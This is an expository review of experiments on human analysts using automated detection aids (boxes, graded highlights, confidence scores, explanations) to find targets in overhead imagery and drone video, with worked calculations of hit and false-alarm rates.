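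Whether people can find the targets an aid misses affects which detector an agency should buy. Suppose a rival aid marks 92% of the targets, but people can find only 40% of the ones it misses. With a full search, the analyst and the rival reach 0.93, while the analyst and the less accurate aid reach 0.98. If analysts search fewer than about 31% of the unmarked images, the rival becomes the better choice. A laboratory test that made analysts search every image could therefore favour the wrong detector for an office too busy to search that many.

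### A neural network as the aid

*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) tested a working deep-learning detector. In the experiment, 120 people searched rendered outdoor scenes for figures carrying weapons. Each scene contained 20 small figures, zero to three of them armed. After searching, observers clicked where the armed figures had been in a second picture, which showed the background and an outline of each figure.

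Each observer did two 20-minute sessions. There were four groups of 30: one had the aid in both sessions, one in neither, one in only the first and one in only the second, so the researchers could separate the effect of the aid from the effect of practice. They told observers to get through as many scenes as possible without rushing. After three practice scenes in each session, observers received no feedback.

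The aid was Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. Deza and colleagues trained it on 420 images and stopped the training early, which left it good but imperfect. It drew a red box around figures it classified as armed and a blue box around those it classified as unarmed, but no box if its score was below 0.8. The published results cover only the smallest figures, which were the hardest for both people and the detector.

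The researchers divided the observers by their hit rate in the first session. Those who beat the detector formed the high-sensitivity group, and the rest the low-sensitivity group. The table gives each group's average sensitivity and the hit and false alarm rates that the published values imply. These rates are rough because they come from averages, not each person's answers.

| | Sensitivity (d') | Armed figures reported | Unarmed figures reported |
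|---|---|---|---|
| High group, no aid | 2.84 | 85% | 3.4% |
| High group, with aid | 3.13 | 88% | 2.6% |
| Low group, no aid | 2.42 | 72% | 3.4% |
| Low group, with aid | 2.62 | 73% | 2.3% |
| Detector alone | 2.78 | 79% | 2.5% |

Deza and colleagues emphasise that only the high group outperformed the detector. The low group did worse with the detector's help than the detector did alone, so its members would have done better by copying every red box. If the estimated rates are about right, they must have left out some armed figures that the detector had correctly boxed in red.

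That contrast arises partly from how the researchers formed the groups, since everyone in the low group had started with a lower hit rate than the detector. The aid raised d' by similar amounts in both groups, 0.29 and 0.20. Second sessions with and without the aid did not differ significantly in d'. The evidence that the aid reduced false reports is firmer, because the reduction was significant in both groups.

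Both groups fell well short of the best possible result. If two observers make unrelated errors and combine their evidence perfectly, the square of their joint d' is the sum of the squares of their separate values. With the detector, that would give about 4.0 for the high group and 3.7 for the low group, but the actual values were 3.13 and 2.62. Some shortfall was unavoidable because a red or blue box conveys less than the detector's full score. The rest could come from people and the detector confusing the same figures or from people overruling good advice, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

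Eye tracking showed that the boxes drew observers' eyes to a target sooner. With the aid on, their gaze was typically within about one degree of a target by the third place they looked, whichever session came first. But the share of targets that observers never looked at did not change significantly.

Observers failed to report some targets that they had looked straight at. The aid may have reduced these recognition errors in the low group (the weaker searchers), where the effect just missed significance, but not in the high group. The low group also worked faster with the aid and got through more scenes, while the high group's overall speed did not change. With the aid, the high group spent about 14 seconds on each scene and the low group about 9. The low group seems to have used the aid largely to save time.

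The errors in Deza and colleagues' experiment came from a real network. Its boxes always fell on people, never on an empty wall, so every error was about whether someone was armed, which an observer could easily get wrong too. The team did not publish how often the detector and the observers misjudged the same people. In 2017, Eckstein and other colleagues reported that people often miss giant targets in scenes but deep networks do not, which suggests that people and networks can make quite different mistakes.

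### Why Sandia used mock aids

In the Sandia letter experiments, Matzen and colleagues chose which images their mock aid would get wrong, because a working aid's errors may fall on images that are also hard for people. They used matched images to keep the mock aid's errors on images of ordinary difficulty.

That design sets the error overlap close to zero. It gives a clear answer for aids whose errors are unrelated to what people find difficult, but it does not cover aids that fail mainly on hard images or mainly on easy ones. All the false cues also fell on letters that looked rather like the target, so nobody had to judge a box around blank background.

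In everyday use, an aid's errors can also come in runs. A network trained without images of snow may fail on every image from one northern airfield and then work well for a week. Matzen and colleagues suspected that people became more vigilant after noticing an error and less vigilant after a long stretch without one, but they could hardly test this because each participant saw the images in a different random order. If they were right, an analyst might miss every failure at the airfield after a week without errors, but noticing the first one might help them catch the rest.

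Mock aids can reproduce some of these patterns. An experimenter can first measure which images people find hard and then place the aid's errors on the hard or the easy ones. This lets the experimenter control the errors and vary how much they overlap with people's, although it can't recreate every regularity in a real network's mistakes.

### Errors on easy images and the loss of trust

When an aid makes an error that no person would make, people may be more likely to catch it, because the right answer is obvious. But they may also conclude that an aid capable of such an error is useless, and reject its good advice too.

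A target detection experiment that Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published in 2006 supports the second prediction. Their aid missed targets either on trials people found easy or on trials they found difficult. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones. They also became more willing to report targets and performed worse overall. In a second experiment, the researchers got similar results whether the aid's errors were misses or false alarms.

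Because the comparison looks at difficult trials in both groups, the loss of trust must have carried over from the easy ones. Distrusting a human colleague on the same grounds would be sensible, since someone who overlooks a tank on an open road will probably overlook one under trees. That inference is less safe for a neural network, which may miss a tank on the road because of an odd shadow and still be better than the analyst at finding tanks under trees.

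Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found evidence for both predictions, though in tasks other than target search. They first had 305 people each judge 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime, or whether someone would want a second date. The researchers then built mock aids that were equally accurate but made mistakes on different cases. One kind erred on cases most people had got wrong, another on cases most had got right, and a third at random.

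Another 596 people judged the cases, saw an aid's advice and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right. For the next 25, they got no feedback but gained or lost ten cents for each answer.

| Aid's errors fall on | First answers that disagreed with the aid | Disagreements in which people switched | Switched when the aid was right (estimated) | Switched when the aid was wrong (estimated) |
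|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases people find hard | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random cases | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Cases people find easy | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients. When the aid erred on easy cases, people followed 12% of its wrong advice, about a third of the rate for the aid with human-like errors. But they also followed less of its correct advice, 36% compared with 47%. They rated it as less useful, less predictable and less accurate, although the two aids were equally accurate.

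Even so, people's accuracy rose slightly more with the aid that erred on easy cases, though the difference was barely significant. That aid was more often right where people were wrong, which gave them more chances to correct their mistakes, but they also missed more of those chances. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people with the human-like aid came closer to the accuracy they would have reached by always choosing the better of their own answer and the aid's.

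The figures may exaggerate the effect of trust. An aid that errs on easy cases gives its bad advice where people are sure of themselves, and they would reject that advice from any source. Its good advice comes mostly on hard cases, where they are less able to tell that it is right. The regression partly adjusts for differences between cases, but it probably can't remove this problem completely. The ratings are harder to explain this way, because people rated the aid as a whole.

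Neither experiment used overhead imagery. Deza and colleagues used a working network but did not compare human-like errors with errors people would not make, and the Sandia researchers held the overlap fixed. These studies therefore did not test what happens when analysts search real satellite or radar images with an aid whose errors vary in this way.

The result would probably change if analysts had to search the imagery, because they can catch an obvious error only if they look at it. A box on bare scrub draws the analyst's attention to the mistake. But if the aid fails to mark a tank in the middle of an open field, an analyst who skips images without boxes will miss it too.

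In the example with 1,000 tiles, the aid produces 9 correct cues and 50 false ones. Analysts who accepted cues at the same rates as the trained radar analysts would report about 8 real targets and 20 false ones. If the false cues instead fell on plainly empty ground, and analysts accepted only 5% of them but such obvious mistakes led them to accept just 60% of the correct cues, they would report about 5 real targets and 2 or 3 false ones.

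Distrust could also lead analysts to search more of the unmarked images. In the earlier table, searching all of these images instead of half raised the joint hit rate from 0.93 to 0.98, if people could find 95% of the targets there. But this gain comes from the 10% of targets that the aid misses, while rejecting correct cues loses targets from the other 90%. If analysts rejected more than about 7% of the correct cues, up from 2%, they would find fewer targets than before, despite searching twice as many unmarked images.

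## Boxes, graded highlights, confidence scores and explanations

A plain box doesn't show how strongly the detector responded. With a threshold of 0.5, a launcher that scores 0.97 and a bush that scores 0.52 get the same red box, while a launcher that scores 0.48 gets none. Analysts might reject more false cues and find more unmarked targets if the display kept some of the information that the threshold removes.

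Designers can present the same detector output in several ways, and each leaves the analyst with a different job.

| Display | What appears on the screen | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Box | An outline around each region that scores above the threshold | Accept or reject each box, and search the rest unaided |
| Graded highlight | Colour that gets stronger as the score rises | Decide how faint a patch is still worth checking |
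| Confidence score | A number beside the box, such as 0.80 | Weigh the number against the look of the object |
| Reference image | A picture of a known launcher | Compare it with the object in the box |
| Heat map of influential pixels | Colour on the pixels that most affected the score | Judge whether the detector responded to the right thing |

Strong colour in a graded highlight means the detector rates a target there as likely. A heat map of influential pixels can look almost identical, but its strong colours mean only that those pixels affected the score for some object, which may not be a target.

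### Colour in proportion to the score

In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) tested graded highlights in seven online experiments. In the first four, people searched grids of handwritten digits for the digit 2. A simulated classifier scored each digit, and digits with higher scores looked darker against a pale background. Only one of these four experiments also tested all-or-nothing highlights.

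In one experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to find ten 2s among 100 digits. They were faster with better classifiers. Even a very weak one, with a sensitivity (d') of 0.75, cut the time to find eight of the ten from 11.4 seconds to 10.7, though Kneusel and Mozer tried several measures on this classifier and advise caution about the result. In another experiment, 41 people found more targets with graded shading than with two shades, one for scores above 0.5 and one for the rest.

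The last three experiments used a real neural network and satellite photographs. People searched greyscale images of American towns and suburbs for McDonald's restaurants. The network had only four layers, so its error rates are outdated by 2026, but the display method would work with any detector that produces scores.

The network scored the 100-by-100-pixel patch around each point in the image, and the researchers smoothed the scores. For the graded version, they tinted each pixel red in proportion to its smoothed score without changing its brightness, so the photograph stayed visible. For the boxed version, a program drew a red square around the highest-scoring spot, then drew another around the next highest outside that area, and continued until the remaining scores fell below 0.5.

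This produced about six boxes per image, and no image contained more than one restaurant. In the two experiments where a third of the images contained no restaurant, at most about 8% of the boxes could have been correct, even lower than the 15% in the example with 1,000 tiles.

| | No highlights | Boxes | Graded highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks per image, when every image had a target (84 people) | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
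| Targets found, when people could keep trying after a wrong click (90 people) | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Targets found, when people gave a single answer (90 people) | 18% | 29% | 34% |

The experiment in the bottom row comes closest to an analyst's work. In the other two, people could keep clicking until they hit the restaurant, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong click, which is feedback that analysts don't get.

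With a single answer, d' was 1.90 without highlights, 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with graded highlights. The network alone scored about 2.0 to 2.2, so people with either display did better than people or the network alone. The advantage of graded highlights over boxes was less certain, because it just missed significance when the researchers calculated d' for each person from only 12 images per display.

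It is also unclear whether highlights raised or lowered the number of false reports. Kneusel and Mozer write that both kinds of highlight led people to mark more places in empty images. However, their hit rates and d' values imply that people marked something in about 22% of empty images without highlights, 11% with boxes and 9% with graded highlights. If false reports did rise, the d' values with highlights should be lower than the published ones, and part of the gain in hits came from people being more willing to report targets.

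About a quarter of the restaurants scored below 0.5 and so had no box. In the experiment with repeated tries, people found significantly more of these restaurants with graded highlights than with boxes or no highlights. Boxes did not measurably reduce the number found. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that graded highlights may avoid the usual problem with cueing, which is that people miss more of the unmarked targets.

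But a restaurant that scored 0.4 was unmarked only in the boxed version. In the graded version it had a faint red tint, so people had a weak cue. A lower threshold would have put boxes on some of the same restaurants. Nobody tested that, so the gain may have come from the extra marks rather than the grading. Restaurants that scored close to zero had almost no tint, and Kneusel and Mozer do not report them separately from those that scored 0.4.

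The faint patches also took time to check. People spent 11.3 seconds on an empty image with graded highlights and 9.6 seconds with boxes. If the same differences held in the 1,000-tile example, people using graded highlights would spend 28 more minutes on the 990 empty tiles and find less than one extra target among the ten.

### Marks on the image and marks beside it

Gastelum (2020) described an experiment in which the Sandia team displayed the output of a mock aid in five ways. The task was much the same letter search as in the team's later experiments. Three of the displays, a box, a coloured mask and a heat map, appeared on the image. The other two, a histogram and a line of text naming the quarter of the image that held the target, appeared beside it. People also searched without an aid.

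People generally did at least as well with these displays as without an aid, even though the mock aid was often wrong. Marks on the image improved speed and accuracy more than information shown beside it did. Matzen and colleagues later wrote that boxes had led to the best performance.

The task probably explains this result. People have to look closely at one small crossbar to tell a T from an L. A box marks a letter without covering it, whereas a mask or heat map puts colour over the strokes they need to see. Text makes people look away from the image, and they still have to search a quarter of it.

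This doesn't necessarily conflict with the restaurant results. The Sandia displays showed the same mock output in different ways, while Kneusel and Mozer's tint also marked places that had no box.

The exception to the benefit depended on the type of error rather than the type of display. Averaged over the displays, a correct mark raised the share of targets found from 74% to over 90%. When the aid left a target unmarked, people still found 75%. They did worse than without an aid only when an image held a T and the aid marked a different letter, which lowered accuracy to 68%. Gastelum gives the unaided level as 71% in one place and 74% in another talk, *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*.

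Participants only had to say whether the image contained a T, so anyone who accepted the wrong letter still gave the correct answer. The errors must have come from people who correctly rejected the mark and then failed to find the real T. An analyst who rejects a false cue can therefore still miss the target by ending the search there. Kneusel and Mozer cite a similar result from mammography by Alberdi and colleagues (2004), who found that a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as no mark.

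The exact position of a box seems to matter less than whether boxes are missing or false. De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert had people count objects with the help of boxes. Badly placed boxes had no significant effect on accuracy or trust, but missing and false boxes affected both. Adding a dot at the centre of each box improved performance. A loose box could still cause problems for an analyst doing something other than counting, such as measuring a vehicle's length.

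### A number beside the box

For *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense*, Riegler, Stewart and colleagues (1998) questioned four crew members of the E-8C, a US Air Force aircraft that watches the ground with radar. The crew had tried software that drew coloured boxes on radar images and labelled missile launchers, for instance as "TEL UP" when the missile was raised. The software also calculated a probability for each object, but the crew had to open a separate window to see it.

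All four operators gave confidence levels the top rating for importance, and three wanted the number displayed with the cue. One suggested a simple figure, such as 60, 70 or 80%, to help with targeting decisions. Three of them rated workload, and on average they found that the separate window slightly increased it and the boxes slightly reduced it. The operators also wanted to be able to hide the aid's output, and Riegler and colleagues recommended an on/off switch. Nobody measured accuracy, so the evaluation shows what the four operators wanted but not whether it would have helped them.

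Medical experiments that Kneusel and Mozer review give some support for hiding the cues at first. Zheng and colleagues (2004) found that marks had little effect when they appeared after radiologists had read an image unaided, but that radiologists found fewer of the unmarked targets when the marks were there from the start. Hupse and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists told cancers from harmless tissue better with a system that scored only the places they asked about than with ordinary marks. A switch for the cues would give imagery analysts the same protection only if they left the cues off while they searched.

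The operator who wanted percentages meant to read them as the chance that the software was right. That works only if the detector is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the objects scoring 0.80 really are targets. Training does not guarantee this. A detector that was calibrated on its test images can also become badly overconfident where targets are rarer:

true odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of a target in the search ÷ odds of a target in the test)

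Suppose that half of the candidate objects in the test images were launchers. A score of 0.80 then implies odds of 4 to 1 that an object is a launcher. If only one candidate in 100 is a launcher in the area the analyst is searching, the true odds are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. An analyst who reads the score as an 80% chance will report many trucks as launchers.

The formula depends on launchers and other objects looking the same as they did in the test. If snow or a new sensor changes their appearance, developers need fresh labelled images to find out what a score of 0.80 means.

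The order of the scores stays the same when targets become rarer or more common, so the highest-scoring object is still the best one to check first. Graded highlights rely mainly on that order. In Kneusel and Mozer's first digit experiment, only one digit in ten was a 2. The distributions they used imply that a digit scored at 0.80 by the classifier with a d' of 0.75 was a 2 only about 18% of the time. The shading still seemed to help, but labeling the same digit "80%" would have been badly wrong.

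But colour may have its own drawbacks. *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022) describes experiments in which people imagined living near a wildfire and decided whether to evacuate. More chose to evacuate when they saw the risk as an array of icons than when they read the same probability as a number. Matzen suggests that people treat pictures of uncertainty as more specific than numbers. If so, a patch of red might prompt more reports than a printed 0.50, though the wildfire task did not involve searching imagery.

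Matzen and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed a machine's output more when it came with high confidence. That helps if high scores are usually right. But a network can give bare scrub a score of 0.97, making the analyst more likely to accept an error they might otherwise have dismissed.

### Explanations and the willingness to agree

Designers often propose explanations as a remedy for errors whose causes analysts cannot see. If analysts could see what led the network to box a patch of scrub, they might discount the box and watch for the same mistake elsewhere. An explanation could also just make the aid more persuasive, so that analysts would accept more of both its correct and its false cues.

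Overall accuracy does not always separate these effects. The trained radar analysts in Setter and colleagues' experiment accepted 84% of correct cues and about 40% of false ones. The table below starts from those rates and adds two hypothetical explanations. One makes analysts more willing to agree with cues without changing their sensitivity, and the other makes them better at rejecting false cues.

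| | Correct cues accepted | False cues accepted | Cues judged correctly if 80% are right | Cues judged correctly if 15% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84% | 40% | 79% | 64% |
| More willing to agree | 92% | 56% | 82% | 51% |
| Better at rejecting | 84% | 20% | 83% | 81% |

Both explanations look useful in a laboratory test where 80% of the cues are right, and they differ by one percentage point, but the persuasive explanation seriously harms performance in a search where 15% of the cues are right. Experimenters therefore need to report separately how people responded to correct and false cues, and trust ratings can't replace those results.

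Reference images have had disappointing results. In Zelnio and Fendley's experiment with optical, infrared and radar images, reference images raised people's trust and confidence and slowed their decisions, but did not clearly improve accuracy. Setter and colleagues' reference pictures did not reduce false reports either. A picture of a launcher should help someone who has forgotten what one looks like, but it helps less when the object on the screen is a dozen bright dots that could be either a launcher or a truck.

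The most favourable result comes from *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (2020). The researchers explained each classification by showing relevant training images in one of three layouts. They found that people given an explanation trusted the classifier appropriately, and that combining a person, the classifier and an understandable explanation led to better decisions.

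Training examples may work better than a standard reference picture because they give people a way to catch the network's mistakes. If a network calls a short truck a launcher and the training images behind that answer all show much longer vehicles, the analyst has a reason to reject the label. The participants judged classifications, though, and did not have to search large scenes for rare targets.

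Matzen and colleagues report less encouraging findings from the wider literature. Users sometimes ignored information about how a model worked, and sometimes came to trust the model too much, even over their own judgement. Matzen and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how well explanations would help users identify a model's errors.

The Sandia team also tested the quality of explanations, but Gastelum and colleagues mention this work without giving a result. The main findings in the summary of the project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, are about types of error, model accuracy and expertise. Sandia's published advice on thresholds and expertise is therefore not evidence that explanations help people reject wrong boxes.

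### What a heat map can and cannot reveal

A program makes a heat map of influential pixels by estimating how much each part of the image affected one output of the network, such as the launcher score for a particular box. One method is to cover small areas in turn, run the network again each time and record how far the score drops. The program then colours the areas that made the most difference.

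If the network draws a box on bare scrub, the colour might fall on a long shadow, which would give the analyst a clue to the error. If it mislabels a truck as a launcher, the colour would probably fall on the truck, much as it would fall on the launcher in a correct detection. The map shows which part of the image led to the detection, but the analyst still has to judge whether that part supports it.

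Heat maps can also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that tools that used heat maps on chest X-rays consistently located signs of disease less well than radiologists did. The comparison did not test how the maps affected users. An analyst might reject a correct detection because the heat map highlighted the wrong object.

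Some of these problems may come from how designers draw the maps. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) points out that most studies keep an explanation's presentation fixed and test only how well people reason with it. A poor result for one colour scheme may therefore be weak evidence about another that covers less of the object.

An explanation map traces a detector's score back to the pixels, so drawing the map better would not help with a target the detector never scored. If the network proposes no candidate region around a launcher, for example, there is no score and therefore no map. A developer who already knows where the launcher is can study how the network responded there and use the result to improve the network, but this does not help an analyst who is still looking for the launcher.

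A detector that scores every patch, like the one in the restaurant experiments, can at least show a faint tint where its response was weak. When it scores a real target close to zero, the target gets no box, no useful score and no visible tint, so the display marks it no differently from empty ground.

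## Aids for infrared and drone video

In video, a detector gets many chances to find the same target. A launcher that scores close to zero in one frame may score higher a moment later, when the drone has moved and the vehicle's side has come into view. But the detector also gets many chances to mistake a bush for a launcher. If an aid marks an object in a share r of the frames, and its results in different frames are unrelated, then over n frames:

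chance of at least one cue = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a detector marks a launcher in half of the frames and a bush in 5% of them. Over 30 frames, about one second of ordinary video, it will almost certainly mark the launcher at least once, but it also has a 79% chance of marking the bush. If the display showed every mark as a cue, boxes would flicker on and off all over the scene. A tracker can prevent this by linking the marks on each object across frames and showing a cue only after they persist. If it required marks in at least 10 of the 30 frames, it would cue 98% of launchers and almost never cue the bush.

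Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that mistakes a bush for a launcher in one frame will probably do so in the next. A box that stays on the bush for a second is therefore little better as evidence than a box in a single frame, though it may look more convincing.

Analysts also have less time to check a cue in video, because the object may leave the view. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which one operator supervises several drones that can stop and wait. A neural network scores the objects it detects. If a score passes a high threshold, the drone sends an alert and stops until the operator has dealt with it. If the score passes only a lower threshold, the drone scans further around the object and sends an alert that expires. The drone dismisses the detection if the score stays below the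 high threshold, so a busy operator might never look at a survivor whom the network had detected but given a low score.

### Counting errors without separate trials

Nobody can count the non-targets in video of open country, just as nobody can in a single image of a forest. Every target-sized patch of every frame could be a chance for a false alarm, so a false alarm rate means little.

In *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, Turner (1995) tried to solve this problem so that the US Air Force could compare people with automatic recognisers. The video came from an infrared targeting pod on an F-16 that made low passes over groups of tanks and support vehicles in Florida and California in 1993. The pod's view was 1.67 degrees wide, and crews said using it was like looking through a soda straw.

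Engineers were already testing three recognisers on this video. Each produced a series of reports, and each report listed the suspected targets at that moment. The engineers plotted two quantities against each other:

hit rate = correct marks ÷ (targets × reports)

false alarms per report = wrong marks ÷ reports

With five targets and five reports, for example, there are 25 chances for a hit. A recogniser that makes 20 correct marks and 10 wrong ones has a hit rate of 80% and two false alarms per report. Dividing by the number of reports made the three recognisers' scores comparable, because they issued 30, 3 and 1 reports a second.

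However, this scale makes flickering errors look small. A recogniser that issues 150 reports in five seconds and marks a bush in 15 of them scores only 0.1 false alarms per report, while a person who points at the same bush once in that time scores one false alarm. If the display shows every mark, the analyst still has to check the bush the recogniser marked.

Turner had twelve people do the task without an aid. Ten were military personnel or engineers familiar with infrared imagery, and two were novices. They watched on a five-inch screen, the size of the F-16's display. In each stretch of about five seconds, they touched everything they thought was a target, starting with the one they were most sure of.

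To draw a curve for each person, Turner pooled the first touches from all the stretches at one site and distance, then added the second touches, and so on. If 35 stretches produce 30 correct first touches and 5 wrong ones, the curve's first point is at 30 hits and 5 ÷ 35 = 0.14 false alarms per stretch. If the second touches add 25 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, the next point is at 55 hits and 15 ÷ 35 = 0.43 false alarms per stretch.

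The participants also rated how likely an outlined square in the video was to contain a target. They had two seconds for each square, and half of the squares contained one. Because the squares were separate trials, Turner could calculate sensitivity from the ratings. In more than half of the individual results, the spread of the evidence clearly differed between targets and non-targets, the problem Stanislaw and Todorov warn about. Turner therefore used a version of d' that gives equal weight to both spreads.

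| Distance to the targets | Hit rate, Florida | Hit rate, California | d', Florida | d', California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 km | 95% | 82% | 3.45 | 2.79 |
| 4–5 km | 83% | 85% | 2.76 | 2.12 |
| 6–7 km | 61% | 68% | 2.08 | 2.27 |
| 8–9 km | 45% | 54% | 1.36 | 1.90 |

The hit rates are those at two false alarms. Across the eight combinations of site and distance, they had a correlation of 0.89 with d', and Turner concluded that the new measure was valid. The relationship was not significant for the California site alone, mainly because of an unexplained result at 4–5 km. Performance fell more steeply with distance in Florida, probably because humid air absorbs infrared energy.

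The method doesn't put people and recognisers on quite the same scale. Participants made fewer touches in some stretches than in others, and Turner divided the number of wrong touches at each position in the order by the total number of touches at that position. Suppose only five of the 35 stretches had a seventh touch, and four of those touches were wrong. Turner's method would add 0.8 false alarms to the total, while dividing by all 35 stretches, as for a recogniser, would add 0.11. A person's curve therefore reaches the level of two false alarms too early, which would make people look worse than they are compared with a recogniser.

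Turner left the comparison with the three recognisers to later work. The 1993 flights had included another comparison, in which a pilot made two passes with a recogniser and two without on each of 29 flights. The detailed results are classified, but Turner writes that the recogniser seemed to excel at long distances, where people did much worse. The pilots were told to follow the recogniser's recommendations exactly on the aided passes, so the flights could not show whether a pilot would catch its mistakes.

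### Turning video into still pictures

An aid can remove the time limit on viewing imagery by saving frames for later. In De Maio and Becker's helicopter simulator, the aid swept the area once, and the aviators reviewed the saved frames from behind cover. This greatly shortened their exposure. They missed few targets with an aid, but more than half of those they missed had never appeared on their screens.

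Records of where the aviators looked help explain those misses. The assigned area covered 270 square degrees. In the sample scans that De Maio and Becker published, aviators who steered the sensor themselves viewed between 150 and more than 400 square degrees. With an aid, they viewed between 48 and slightly over 100. They checked the aid's detections and then searched a small area around the main group of vehicles, so they were unlikely to see an unmarked vehicle away from that group.

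Here, the evidence that people searched less comes from the area they viewed, though only in a few examples, whereas in the letter experiments it came mainly from response times. People may have searched less because of the display more than because they trusted the aid. Stepping through 92 saved frames was slow and monotonous, while an aviator steering the sensor could find the main group in a wide view and then zoom in. The aviators also disliked seeing the scene in fragments. De Maio and Becker recommended adding a wide view to the saved frames.

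Even so, the aviators rated their workload slightly better with the aids. On a scale where 7 was best, they gave 5.7 to the aid that combined infrared with radar, 5.1 to the infrared-only aid and 4.8 to manual search.

Saving frames worked in this experiment because the vehicles were stationary. Even with the better aid, the aviators needed about three and a half minutes to complete and send the target list. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour would have travelled more than a kilometre in that time.

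### One, two or four drone feeds

An analyst looking for moving targets may have to watch several live feeds at once. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) first measured how well people do this without an aid. They showed 24 people one-minute clips from a small drone, with one, two or four on screen at a time.

People found about 75% of the targets whether they watched one, two or four clips. False reports rose from an average of 1.4 with one clip to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four. But four clips show about four times as much ground as one, and false reports per clip hardly changed, at 1.4, 1.1 and 1.2. Whether people's judgement got worse therefore depends on whether errors are counted in total or per clip. Targets that stayed in view longer were detected more often, with a correlation of 0.70 between exposure time and detection.

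In a separate part of the experiment, 22 of the 24 people rated short video clips as easier to interpret than still pictures. Carretta and colleagues suggest this is because video provides more context.

Their second experiment added a mock aid and used simulated video of city roads. Each five-minute video showed over 250 parked vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open. The better version of the aid marked nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles. The worse version marked six targets and five other vehicles. Eighteen people took part in three groups of six, and everyone watched one, two and four feeds.

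| Share of targets found | One feed | Two feeds | Four feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.5% |
| Aid that marked 60% of targets | 97.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Aid that marked 90% of targets | 97.5% | 94.6% | 91.3% |

Neither aid significantly changed the share of targets people found, the number of false reports or the workload. Adding feeds raised the average workload score on a NASA questionnaire from 10.8 with one feed to 22.6 with two and 56.3 with four.

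Carretta and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of benefit. The task was so easy that people found about 95% of the targets without help, and the cues were visual, so people still had to look at every screen to notice them. The researchers recommend trying sounds or vibrations that direct the operator to the right feed.

The small groups are another reason for caution. Given the variation between people, the better aid could have raised or lowered the share of targets found with four feeds by about five percentage points. The experiment rules out a large effect in this easy task, but not a modest one.

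The averages give a minimum for the share of unmarked targets that people found. With the worse aid, people found 94.6% of all targets, averaged over the three numbers of feeds. Even if that included every marked target, they must have found at least 86% of the unmarked ones. In the letter experiments, people often found fewer than half of the unmarked targets. A poor aid evidently doesn't always stop people from searching when the targets are common and easy to see. The same calculation is of little use for the better aid, which left only one target in ten unmarked.

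Real drone video left more room for improvement than the simulated scenes. In a third experiment, 16 people without an aid found 78% of the targets with one feed and 68% with four, though the clips differed between the two conditions. With four feeds, halving the width and height of each picture raised the average number of false reports from 1.9 to 3.3 but did not change the share of targets found. Carretta and colleagues tested aids only on the simulated scenes, where people needed little help.

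### Motion detectors and neural networks

Hild, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Pilot study on real-time motion detection in UAS video data*, tested a working algorithm that detects movement in drone video. Ten people looked for moving targets with and without it, and the researchers also compared selecting targets by gaze with using a mouse. Combining gaze input with the algorithm reduced workload and increased correct selections "up to 62%", which could mean a gain of as much as 62% or a rise to 62% of the targets.

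In either case, this is the most favourable result here for an aid on moving targets. The reported gain is for the algorithm and gaze input together, so it does not show how much an analyst would gain from adding the algorithm to an ordinary mouse-driven display. Hild and colleagues point out that such algorithms also create extra work, because people have to interact with the output.

A motion detector separates the movement of objects from that of the camera, so analysts can predict some of its errors. For example, it may mark a swaying branch, and it will not mark a parked launcher. A neural network trained on the appearance of targets can also find parked vehicles, but its errors are harder to predict.

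Some conditions in which a network fails are easy to recognise, however. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three types of network that detect people in drone imagery for search and rescue. In low light, all three found nobody in either of two datasets, at any threshold. Results were similar on real drone imagery taken at night. In general, the networks failed mainly by missing people, and the boxes they still drew were mostly in the right place.

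Neither a lower threshold nor more frames would help with such a failure. In the formula for repeated frames, r would be 0, so the chance of a cue would stay at 0 however long the person remained in view. After a mountain rescue in Australia, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) argued that search teams should use a low threshold and let a pilot check the doubtful detections. That works only if the network gives the missing person a score above 0. Analysts may not know why a network fails in the dark, but a team can test for such a failure beforehand and, if it finds one, tell analysts to search without the network after dusk.

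A network that does well in the laboratory may not work in the field. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* cites a search for a lost hiker in Japan in which two networks that had looked promising in the lab did not prove reliable on the drone images.

These results concern the networks alone. Two recent experiments included people but gave them little searching to do. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), participants in virtual reality saw the view from a simulated drone flying over a landscape. They judged whether each object was a target while a coloured reticle, or aiming mark, showed an AI's answer. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) used the same kind of task to study how the speed of advice affects trust. One version of its AI answered immediately but was programmed to be right only 78% of the time.

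Both experiments had 20 targets and 30 non-targets in each eight-minute block, so researchers could calculate a proper false alarm rate, which Turner's open-country video did not allow. But two fifths of the objects were targets, and participants judged them one at a time. The task is therefore closer to naming ships with an aid's advice than to searching hours of video for a rare launcher.

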